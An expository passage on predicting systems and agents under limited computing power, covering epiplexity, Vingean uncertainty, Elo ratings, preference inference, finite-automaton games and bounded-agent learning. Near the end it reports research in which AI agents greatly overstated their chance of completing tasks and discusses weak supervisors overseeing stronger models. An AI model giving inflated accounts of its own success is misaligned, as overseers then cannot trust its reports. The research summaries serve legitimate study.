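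Other comparisons favour physics-based models. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physical system forecast wind speed near the ground substantially better at every range, although statistical corrections to both systems made the gap much smaller. The result also depends on the type of weather. GeekWeek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą*, a Polish news report, describes a 2026 paper in which Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared learned models with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on record-breaking events from 2018 to 2020. The learned models often did better in ordinary weather, but they underpredicted temperatures in record heatwaves, and their errors grew with the size of the record.

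Training a model for low average error can also blur its forecasts. If a cold front might arrive in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is a weak front spread over both, which the atmosphere would not produce. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* (2026) describes this blurring and a training method that reduces it. The Met Office says that its learned model, FastNet, is about as accurate as its physical global model.

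So for ordinary weather at this level of detail, a modeller doesn't have to work through every step of the physics. Skipping steps can save a lot of time with little loss of accuracy, at least where the future resembles the training data. This doesn't refute Wolfram, whose claim is about exact states.

### Less time, longer program

The laws of fluid motion fit on a page, but computing with them takes a long time. A learned weather model runs in under a minute, though it contains many millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues measure what such a model has learned using epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

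To find it, take every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program P, add its own length to the number of bits needed to record the data X with its help, and choose the program with the smallest total:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E means the average over the possible data. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer. With a million bits of data, for example, the choice might be between these three programs:

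| Program | Its length in bits | Bits left to record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as coin tosses | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the main patterns | 5,000 | 700,000 | 705,000 |
| Uses many minor patterns too | 60,000 | 690,000 | 750,000 |

The second program has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, and the same is true of a secure pseudorandom generator's output for an observer without the seed.

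Finzi and colleagues tested the idea by training language models to predict elementary automata 48 steps ahead. For rule 15, whose behaviour is periodic, the models soon learned all there was to learn. For rule 30 they made no progress, which fits Israeli and Goldenfeld's failure to find a summary of it. For rule 54 they kept improving slowly, so its epiplexity was high. Israeli and Goldenfeld had reported a trivial summary for rule 54, so a system can contain a lot of learnable structure even when its simplest exact summary is useless.

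The Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, is an example of this structure. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An observer with enough time can predict any board with a short program that applies these two rules repeatedly. Predicting a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells 400 steps ahead this way takes 400 million cell updates.

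An observer without that much time can look for gliders instead. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, which the observer can work out with one division. But the observer's program now has to contain the shapes of gliders and other common objects, and what happens when they collide. This makes it much longer than the program that applies the rules, though it is also much faster.

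The best program for an observer short of computing time may be longer than the program that generates the target. This reverses the usual assumption that a more limited observer needs a simpler model, and it gives one sense in which Hayek's conclusion can be true. An observer short of both time and memory is worst off, because it can neither run the rules nor store the catalogue.

Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life behaves this way for every such observer, and they think a proof would be difficult. Their evidence comes from rule 54, where they compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the rows in between. With little computing, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity at first rose as they gave it more. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably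 because that model had learned the short rule itself. They expect such a drop to be unusual. With most natural data, more computing should reveal more structure, because no observer would have enough computing power to simulate the underlying physics.

### What the data-processing inequality leaves open

An observer that already has a system's rules can still learn something by simulating the system. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because Shannon's measure of information does not depend on how long it takes to work something out.

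Suppose someone multiplies two random 1,000-bit prime numbers and publishes the product. The product determines the primes, so by Shannon's measure, telling an observer what they are provides no information. Yet no known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, so an observer who needed them would learn a great deal from being told. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the general point that a transformation that adds no Shannon information can make existing structure accessible to an observer with limited computing power.

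The order of the data can matter for the same reason. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Both formats contain the same total information by Shannon's measure, but it is easy to work out the position from the moves and hard to guess the moves from the position. The models trained with the position first had more left to predict but also extracted more structure. They later did about as well as the other models at chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

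None of this breaks the inequality, which limits what an observer can learn. Computing time determines how much the observer can learn within that limit. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds that this also depends on what the observer starts with. Price histories from a simulator may contain a lot of structure for someone who sees only the prices, but much less for someone who also has the simulator's code.

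Epiplexity has weaknesses of its own. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, and the result depends on which networks they use. Their quicker method, which adds up how far the error at each stage of training exceeds the final error, typically gives values several times as large as their more rigorous one, though the two usually rank data in a similar order. The amount of epiplexity they can prove is also much smaller than the amounts they measure. Assuming that certain cryptographic functions exist, they show that for some data epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is only about 20 for a million bits.

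*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls epiplexity a static quantity because it measures how much structure is available, but not the irreversible costs of learning that structure in a limited time. Finzi and colleagues themselves stress that epiplexity counts all learnable structure, whether or not it helps with a given task. For example, a random password has almost no epiplexity, but it was more useful to the tourist in the locked room than the whole library.

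## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

An observer of the Game of Life who knows about gliders can skip most of the calculation. Someone predicting an agent can take a different shortcut by ignoring how the agent works and asking what would be sensible for it to do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The predictor assigns the agent the beliefs it ought to have in its situation and some plausible desires, then expects it to do whatever best serves those desires.

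Suppose a chess computer can capture an undefended queen. To predict its move from its circuits, a physicist would have to follow currents through millions of transistors, and a programmer would have to work through its code. A club player assumes that the computer is trying to win and sees in a second that it will take the queen.

The club player uses their own chess skill in place of the computer's calculation. But this works only if the predictor can find the best move, which is often impossible when the other player is much stronger.

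### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state of mind in which someone can't predict a more intelligent agent's exact actions but is confident of their outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

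The main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so they can't have predicted its moves in their heads. They still knew that it would steer the game towards winning positions. According to the Arbital article *Vinge's Principle*, as people learn how strong a chess program is, they become more sure that it will win and less sure of its next move.

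The argument applies only to predicting every move without a machine. Even a beginner can predict some of a grandmaster's moves, such as an obvious recapture, and anyone with Deep Blue's program and a fast enough computer could find all of Deep Blue's moves by running the program.

Someone can be unsure of every move and yet sure of the result, even though the result depends only on the moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a human observer gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue chooses its move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to play far better.

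For example, suppose that ten times in a game the observer sees two plausible moves, one of which loses, and can't tell which, so it gives each a probability of 50 per cent. RandomBlue, which chooses at random with those probabilities, has only one chance in 1,024 of avoiding all ten mistakes, whereas Deep Blue will avoid them all if it can see far enough ahead. The observer knows that Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good, even without knowing which those are.

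The observer should therefore treat a surprising move by RandomBlue as a probable blunder, but treat one by Deep Blue as evidence that it has found something the observer missed and that its opponent's prospects have become worse.

In a simple enough game, greater intelligence gives no advantage. An adult who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose, even to a superhuman opponent.

### One number for each chess player

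Chess federations turn this kind of confidence into numbers with the Elo system, which gives each player a single rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher than B's, then

E_A = 1 / (1 + 1/10) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Over 100 games, A should score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. With a rating gap of 800 points, A's expected score rises to about 0.99 per game.

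The ratings are calculated only from game results, without examining the moves. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. If K is 20, the stronger player in this example gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

If there are no draws, a 91 per cent chance of winning leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the result. A spectator who thinks four moves are equally likely has 2 bits of uncertainty about the next move alone. The result is therefore much easier to predict than the moves that lead to it.

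A thousand players can form 499,500 pairs, and 1,000 ratings are enough to forecast the result for every pair. This is possible because the ratings treat strength as a single quantity. If A's style usually beats B's, B's usually beats C's, and C's usually beats A's, all three players could have the same rating, and the ratings would wrongly forecast an even game for every pair.

The forecast also assumes that both players want to win. If the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose, an expected score of 0.91 is far too high, and a very strong player is better than most at making a deliberate loss look genuine. A predictor who can't follow a target's reasoning therefore depends heavily on being right about its goals.

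### Working out what the target wants

A player who has lost 100 chess games in a row may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and play well. These explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the player took lessons.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is very general. They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy π, which gives its action in every situation. A reward function R states how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's reasoning, along with its biases and mistakes. An observer who knows π has to find a pair (p, R) with

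p(R) = π

For any policy π, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. So even an observer who knows all of an agent's behaviour can't rule out any goals from that alone.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and argue that it does not solve the problem, because three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

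- The agent has no goals and follows π regardless.
- The agent's only goal is to do whatever π prescribes, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent's only goal is to avoid doing what π prescribes, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The three absurd pairs are so simple because each can be built from the simplest pair (p, R) that fits. Adding one instruction to that pair's shortest description, to apply p to R, gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. The shortest description of each absurd pair is therefore longer than that of the simplest pair by at most a small constant (in any reasonable programming language).

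A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then applies p, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If (p, R) describes someone who wants to win at chess and plays well, then (−p, −R) describes someone who wants to lose and goes about it in exactly the wrong way. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few instructions, and the proof doesn't establish which is shorter.

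None of this depends on the observer being less capable than the target. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system trying to learn what people want could not do so from their behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations alone, however intelligent it was.

That conclusion holds only if the correct explanation isn't also the simplest, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a full account of someone's goals and biases would contain a huge amount of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple method of separating goals from mistakes, despite long effort. In a talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be like "humans are fully rational".

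The first of these reasons is weak. Human behaviour is itself very complicated, and if brains produce it using something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain them too. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer.

The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by a starting state and some laws, but one could instead propose a single law that lists everything that happens. By the same construction, this absurd theory is only a few instructions longer than the best real one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A defender could reply that physicists agree about where laws end and starting states begin, while people often disagree about whether a choice was a mistake or showed what someone really wanted. A brain may not contain a single division into goals and reasoning for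 an observer to find. This reply makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

The choice of explanation makes no difference when an observer is predicting a policy it already knows. It matters when the observer has to reason from the target's goals because the target's actions are too hard to work out, as with Deep Blue, or when the target's abilities change. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need further assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions. A spectator at a chess tournament assumes that the players want to win and is nearly always right, but such assumptions may work poorly for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

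Some predictions need only a vague idea of the target's goals. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, because wasting less electricity helps with almost any purpose that uses it.

### Opponents with limited memory

In the game of matching pennies, unlike in the earlier cases, the target has a reason to mislead the predictor. In each round, two players choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the evader wins if they differ. The matcher therefore benefits from predicting the evader, who benefits from being unpredictable.

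Game theorists have worked out how much larger the matcher must be to succeed when the players are finite automata. A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its size is that number. Its current state determines its choice, and its next state depends on its current state and the opponent's choice. For example, an automaton that chooses heads after a win and tails after a loss needs two states.

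If the designer knows exactly which evader the matcher will face, the matcher can be a copy of that evader and win every round, so it needs at most n states against an evader with n states. If the designer knows everything about the evader except its starting state, n² states are enough for the matcher to win all but a finite number of rounds, according to *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020).

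A matcher that must be ready for any evader of a given size needs to be far larger than the evader. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that if the smaller automaton has size n and the larger one's size is only polynomial in n, such as n² or n^10, the larger one's advantage disappears in the long run as both grow. Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a proof in which the evader protects itself by tossing coins before the game.

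Suppose the evader has 1,000 states. Its designer tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and builds it to play the results in order, over and over. If the matcher begins a cycle in a particular state, its chance of matching at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses is less than one in 400 million. Even if the matcher has a million states, the probability that any of them would do so well is at most about 0.2 per cent.

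The matcher does so badly because a million states amount to only 20 bits of memory, and the sequence has 1,000 bits. To store the whole sequence, it would need 2^1,000 states. The tosses are part of the evader's design, so it uses its memory only to keep its place. As in Hayek's argument, the exponential gap comes partly from the choice of unit. Measured in bits, the matcher's memory has to be about as large as the list of moves built into the evader.

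Having exponentially more states than the other player is also enough for effective prediction. *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (Neyman) says that a player predicts another effectively if it can make a best reply in most rounds, whatever the payoffs are. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows how large the predicting player must be. In matching pennies, when k is large, a matcher with 2.001^k states wins nearly every round against any evader with k states. A matcher with 1.999^k states does almost as well, so there is no sudden drop at 2^k.

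A bound they use also shows that a matcher with 2^(k/2) states, which has half as many bits of memory, cannot guarantee matching more than about 89 per cent of the rounds in the long run. The same trade-off applies to recording coin tosses, where a record with half as many bits as tosses gets at least 11 per cent of the tosses wrong.

The matcher doesn't need a complete model of the evader. Makarov points out that to keep winning once it has started, the matcher needs to know only how the evader behaves while losing. There are about 10^24 ways to specify a ten-state evader, but fewer than 41,000 patterns that such an evader could follow while losing every round. An older method, which tests every possible evader, would need a matcher with about 10^25 states, whereas Makarov's construction needs fewer than a billion.

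Even then, the matcher may need an extremely long time to start winning, because it tries one pattern until it loses a round, then another, and the number of patterns grows roughly as 2^n. Against an evader with 100 states, it could have to play more than 10^30 rounds. A matcher with unlimited memory can learn from earlier rounds, so the number of rounds has to grow only somewhat faster than k log k.

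### Random play as a defence

An evader that can toss a fair coin in every round needs only one state. A matcher of any size will then be right half the time on average, because there is nothing to predict. If the coin instead lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the matcher can win 60 per cent of the rounds by always choosing heads, but even the most intelligent matcher can't do better on average. The simplest possible agent can therefore be safe from the most capable one in this game, although it gives up any chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

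This defence works only for someone who knows which probabilities to use. In matching pennies they are obvious. In chess, a player who chose legal moves at random would lose quickly, and nobody can calculate a perfect strategy for the whole game. The defence also guarantees only what the game is worth to the player, which could be a steady loss in an unfair game.

Limited memory can even help when the players' interests partly coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player always gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know how many rounds there will be, they can reason that they should defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Neyman showed in 1985 that this need not happen with automata. If both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states in a game of T rounds, and the game is long enough, there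 are strategies that give each player within 1/k of the full-cooperation payoff, and neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. One reason is that an automaton with too few states cannot count down to the last round.

### Targets that learn

The automata can react to each other, but their rules never change. A person or a trading program may change its rules as it learns about its opponents, so that an accurate model of it soon goes out of date.

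*Agents Learning about Agents* (Vidal and Durfee, 1997) classifies agents by how deeply they model others. In a market, a level 0 trader remembers only which prices were profitable. A level 1 trader predicts what the others will bid, and a level 2 trader also models how the others predict. Vidal and Durfee show that a deeper model can be easier to learn. With 100 situations, four possible actions and ten possible rewards, their formula shows that about 1,400 examples are enough to learn what another agent does in each situation with 90 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent confidence. For learning the reward for every action in every situation, the formula gives about 9,200. The agent that models the other's actions has an advantage, though, because it already knows its own best reply to whatever the other does.

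They also give a simple model of a moving target. At each step, learning multiplies the error in the predictor's model by λ, and then the target changes its behaviour in a share v of situations. The error settles where

e = v / (1 − (1 − v)λ)

Suppose the target changes a tenth of its behaviour at each step (v = 0.1). A predictor that corrects 40 per cent of its errors per step (λ = 0.6) remains wrong about 22 per cent of the time, while one that corrects only 10 per cent is wrong more than half the time. A simple predictor that learns quickly can therefore be more accurate than a sophisticated one that learns slowly.

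Two agents trying to predict each other may never settle into fixed behaviour, and Wolpert's theorem on mutual inference shows that they cannot both predict perfectly if their setups are independent. Vidal and Durfee prove that if all the agents do settle into fixed behaviour, the deeper models become useless. A trader could then ignore why the others act as they do and remember only the best action for each situation.

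### Language models predicting themselves and each other

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests 21 open models to see whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model could. It compares each model's answers to direct questions about language with the probabilities that the model assigns to words and sentences. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of another model with nearly identical knowledge.

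An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions such as "If you had to continue this sentence, what would be the second character of your answer?" They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two main models.

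| Target | Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could, so GPT-4o's greater capability didn't make it better than Llama at predicting Llama. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent. Llama also predicted GPT-4o more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama, though GPT-4o may be easier to predict.

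Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer and then working out the property in question, such as the answer's second character. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long output, for example when asked to name the main character of a story they would write. The 2025 paper raises the possibility that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that could produce such a gap in accuracy without any introspection. On either account, a predictor that resembles its target may do better than a more capable but less similar one.

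Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared for at least one broader tendency. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One model may therefore be able to learn another's general habits even if the other's exact words remain hard to predict.

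Models can also be poor at predicting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked AI agents to estimate their chance of completing a task before, during and after the attempt. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only these agents' past success rate would have given a much better average forecast, just as someone who doesn't understand chess moves can use players' ratings to predict who will win.

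Imitation is a different test from prediction, because a student model can copy a stronger model's answers without being able to predict what the stronger model will do next. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the students had learned its style much better than its knowledge. On tasks that the training examples did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap in ability.

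Supervising a more capable model requires less than predicting it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much smaller GPT-2 (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve with correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scored 60 per cent and GPT-4 could reach 90, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 75. The smaller model didn't have to predict GPT-4's answers or understand how it reached them. Its labels, despite their errors, showed GPT-4 which task to do, and GPT-4 already had much of the ability to do it.

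## Whether a modeller can detect and repair what it leaves out

GPT-4 could make up for many of its supervisor's wrong labels, but a modeller usually has to find its own errors, and it can never find some of them.

Suppose a program controls a gas boiler and its only sensor is a room thermometer. If the boiler starts to leak carbon monoxide, the leak doesn't affect the room's temperature or how it responds to the program's actions. The program gets the same readings with the leak as without it, so no analysis of those readings will reveal the gas.

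### Situations that look the same whatever the agent does

*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) describes the smallest summary that suits an agent with such blind spots. The original theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, is about machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Two beginnings of a string count as the same if every continuation gives the same result after either one. For a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, the beginnings 0 and 11 are the same, and so are 1 and 01. These two classes cover every beginning, so the smallest such machine has two states.

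Nixon replaces the beginning of a string with what an agent has seen so far, and the continuation with a way of behaving from then on. The ways of behaving are small controllers, each with a limited number of internal states and a clock that runs for a fixed number of steps. Two histories h and h′ belong together if, for every such controller π,

P(future observations | h, π) = P(future observations | h′, π)

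Like the causal states, the resulting summary is the smallest that predicts as well as the full history, in this case for anything these controllers would observe. It is unique apart from its labels. An agent restricted to fewer controllers may be able to group more histories together, but it never has to separate histories that were already grouped, so a weaker agent never needs a finer summary.

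Nixon's histories contain only observations, but they must also include the agent's past actions, because an action can change the target without any immediate sign. If pressing a button silently arms an alarm, someone who has pressed it should expect different things later from someone who hasn't, even if both have seen the same things so far.

How an agent chooses actions affects what it can detect. Nixon proves this with an example much like this one. Two boxes each have buttons A and B, and they behave identically unless someone presses A and then B, which makes one box show X and the other Y. A controller with one internal state, no clock and no source of randomness always presses the same button, so it never sees the difference. If it tosses a coin before each press, it will press A and then B in a quarter of its attempts.

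Nixon proves that an agent loses nothing by planning with the summary if its goal is defined on its own record of observations and actions, because every controller then gets the same average result in the summary as in the full environment. The boiler program can therefore ignore carbon monoxide if its goal is to keep the thermometer at 20 °C while moving the gas valve as little as possible.

The proof no longer applies if the goal is to keep the people in the room alive. Nixon's example is a standard test problem in which an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. Opening the wrong door loses the agent 100 points, but that penalty depends on where the tiger is, which the observations don't record. Nixon can give only a bound on the loss in such cases, and in the tiger problem that bound is too loose to be useful.

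Finding the summary can also be impractical. Nixon's exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so an agent small enough to need the summary often couldn't compute it.

### Growing confidence in a wrong model

Other errors leave traces that a modeller could find if it looked. Suppose a machine prints 010101…, and a modeller assumes that each symbol comes from an independent toss of a coin with an unknown bias. It starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After an even number n of symbols, its estimate of the chance of a 1 is ½, with a standard deviation of

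1 / (2√(n + 3))

This is about 0.05 after 100 symbols and 0.005 after 10,000. The modeller becomes more confident that half the symbols are 1s, which is correct. But it can only guess each symbol, although 1 bit of memory would be enough to predict the sequence perfectly.

Checking successive pairs reveals the error. If the symbols were independent and equally likely, 00, 01, 10 and 11 would each make up about a quarter of the pairs. The first 100 symbols contain 99 overlapping pairs, and none is 00 or 11. With fair, independent tosses, the chance of this is 1 in 2^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29.

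Bayesian learning does not include this check. It moves belief from one hypothesis to another according to how well each predicts the data, and here every hypothesis assumes independence. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 what happens in the long run when no hypothesis is true. If the observations are independent draws from a distribution p, then under fairly general conditions belief concentrates on the hypotheses q with the smallest value of

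D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record each observation with a code designed for q instead of p. The alternating symbols aren't independent draws, but the outcome is similar. A coin that gives a 1 with probability θ needs an average of

½ log₂ (1/θ) + ½ log₂ (1/(1 − θ))

bits a symbol, which is lowest when θ is ½. The modeller therefore settles on the best of its hypotheses without learning how bad that one is. Even comparing its expected and actual performance wouldn't help, because a fair coin should cost 1 bit a symbol and this sequence does.

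If several hypotheses are equally good, the modeller may never settle on one. Suppose it considers only two coins, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time, but the real coin is fair. If the modeller starts from even odds, the odds in favour of the second coin are 3^(H − T) after H heads and T tails. A surplus of 100 heads is not unusual in 10,000 tosses, and it makes those odds about 5 × 10^47 to one. Eventually tails will lead by as much, and the modeller will become just as sure of the first coin.

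The hard part for a modeller is including the right hypothesis among those it considers. If it had given alternation even a one-in-a-million chance at the start, it would soon have favoured it, because each symbol doubles the odds of alternation over a fair coin. After 30 symbols, alternation would be about 1,000 times as likely as a fair coin.

Checks have the same weakness, because each one finds only certain patterns. The sequence 00110011… passes a check on pairs, since all four pairs are equally common, but fails a check on triples, because 000, 010, 101 and 111 never occur. For every length k, there is a repeating sequence that passes every check on blocks of up to k symbols but fails the check on blocks of k + 1. Checking blocks of 20 symbols takes about a million tallies, so a modeller with little memory can check only short blocks.

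Finding a pattern can take more memory than using it. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues write that an agent with room for only two symbols can't detect the pattern in AABAAB, because that requires room for three. Such an agent could still predict the sequence if someone gave it the rule that B follows AA, and A follows AB or BA. To discover the rule, it would also have to remember what had followed each pair before.

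### Settling or continuing to learn

A modeller that knows all its hypotheses are wrong could refuse to settle on any of them. The AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis" in 2024. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. It should instead keep adjusting an approximate one to new experience.

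Continual updating can help even if the world's rules never change. Suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict each day's temperature, which follows a smooth yearly curve between 0 °C and 20 °C. If it always predicts 10 °C, the best fixed number, it is wrong by 6.4 degrees on average. If it predicts yesterday's temperature instead, it is wrong by only about 0.1 degrees. An agent with more memory could learn the whole curve and stop updating, but this one has to keep updating its number to stay that accurate.

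Continual updating can also make predictions worse. On the sequence 010101…, an agent that always predicts that the last symbol will repeat is wrong every time, while one that has settled on always predicting 0 is right half the time. An agent that kept re-estimating the frequency of 1s from the last ten symbols would keep estimating 50 per cent.

It isn't obvious what it means for a limited agent to stop learning. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent by a finite set of internal states, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for moving to the next state. Anything the agent learns is part of its state, so even an agent that never stops learning follows fixed rules. In one of the paper's two senses of convergence, an agent has converged once the number of states needed to produce its future behaviour can't fall further. The agent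 that stores yesterday's temperature has converged in this sense, although the number it stores changes every day.

Lewandowski and colleagues make the big world hypothesis precise by putting the agent inside its environment. The Game of Life is one environment that fits their definition. The agent would be a pattern in a finite region of an infinite board, and would exchange inputs and outputs with the cells around it. Because the region is finite, the agent can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. A larger agent can produce more sequences, but no agent can be as large as the board.

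They then propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent does over a fixed number of future steps, and in the second term the program can use the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action scores low because the first term is small, and one that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help shorten the program. A high score requires complex behaviour that follows from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity limits its score, and that more capacity allows a higher one.

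Since no program can compute K in general, they use prediction errors instead. One copy of the agent's predictor stays as it is, a second copy keeps learning, and the score is the total of

(error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)²

They prove that if an agent pursuing this score stops learning, it does worse than it could have. But this follows almost directly from the definition, because without learning the two copies are identical and the score is zero. The proof doesn't show that an agent with another goal, such as heating a house, would do better by continuing to learn.

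In the experiments, the agent saw only its own actions, so it had to choose actions that a predictor would get right if it kept learning but wrong if it were frozen. Agents whose networks only multiplied and added kept this up. They produced slowly changing waves, and their scores rose a little with wider networks and a lot with deeper ones. Agents with ReLU networks, a common nonlinear kind that can represent many more functions, collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. So a network that can represent more functions won't necessarily be able to keep learning. The experiments had no outside world, though, so they couldn't test whether continual learning helps a small agent cope with a large world.

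### New instruments and outside memory

The boiler program could not detect the carbon monoxide however much it learned from its thermometer, so it needs a new instrument, in this case a gas alarm.

A boiler program may have no way to detect that it needs a new instrument. It could try instruments at random and keep those that improved its predictions, and it might then add a second thermometer. But it would discard a carbon monoxide alarm, because carbon monoxide doesn't help predict the temperature. People fit these alarms because they know the gas has killed other people, which the program can't observe.

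If the modeller lacks memory, it can write things down. The agent with room for two symbols could find the pattern in AABAAB by keeping its tallies on paper. In principle, this removes the memory limit. A machine with only four internal states and six written symbols can run any program, given enough tape and time. Hayek's machine for predicting a brain would be a more elaborate outside aid.

Outside memory has two limits. It contains only what someone chose to record, so a meteorologist who kept only the corrected rainfall can't look up the wind speed later. Using it also takes time. A table of every possible block of 40 binary symbols has about 10^12 entries, and reading it once at a million entries a second would take almost 13 days.

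### Checking an answer instead of modelling its source

Sometimes a modeller can get a reliable answer from a more capable agent without being able to predict or understand that agent. Suppose the modeller wants to know the factors of 8051. Dividing by each prime number in turn finds a factor on the 23rd division. If the agent claims that 8051 = 83 × 97, the modeller can check this with one multiplication. The check doesn't depend on how the agent found the factors or whether it is usually honest.

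The gap between finding factors and checking them is far wider for the product of two random 1,000-bit primes. Finding the primes is infeasible, as far as anyone knows, but a laptop can check them in a tiny fraction of a second.

Many claims have no known short proof. In the board game Hex, for example, a player may claim to have a winning strategy from a given position. Proving this by listing a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make could take longer than the age of the universe. But a checker may still be able to test the claim by asking the player questions that the player can't predict.

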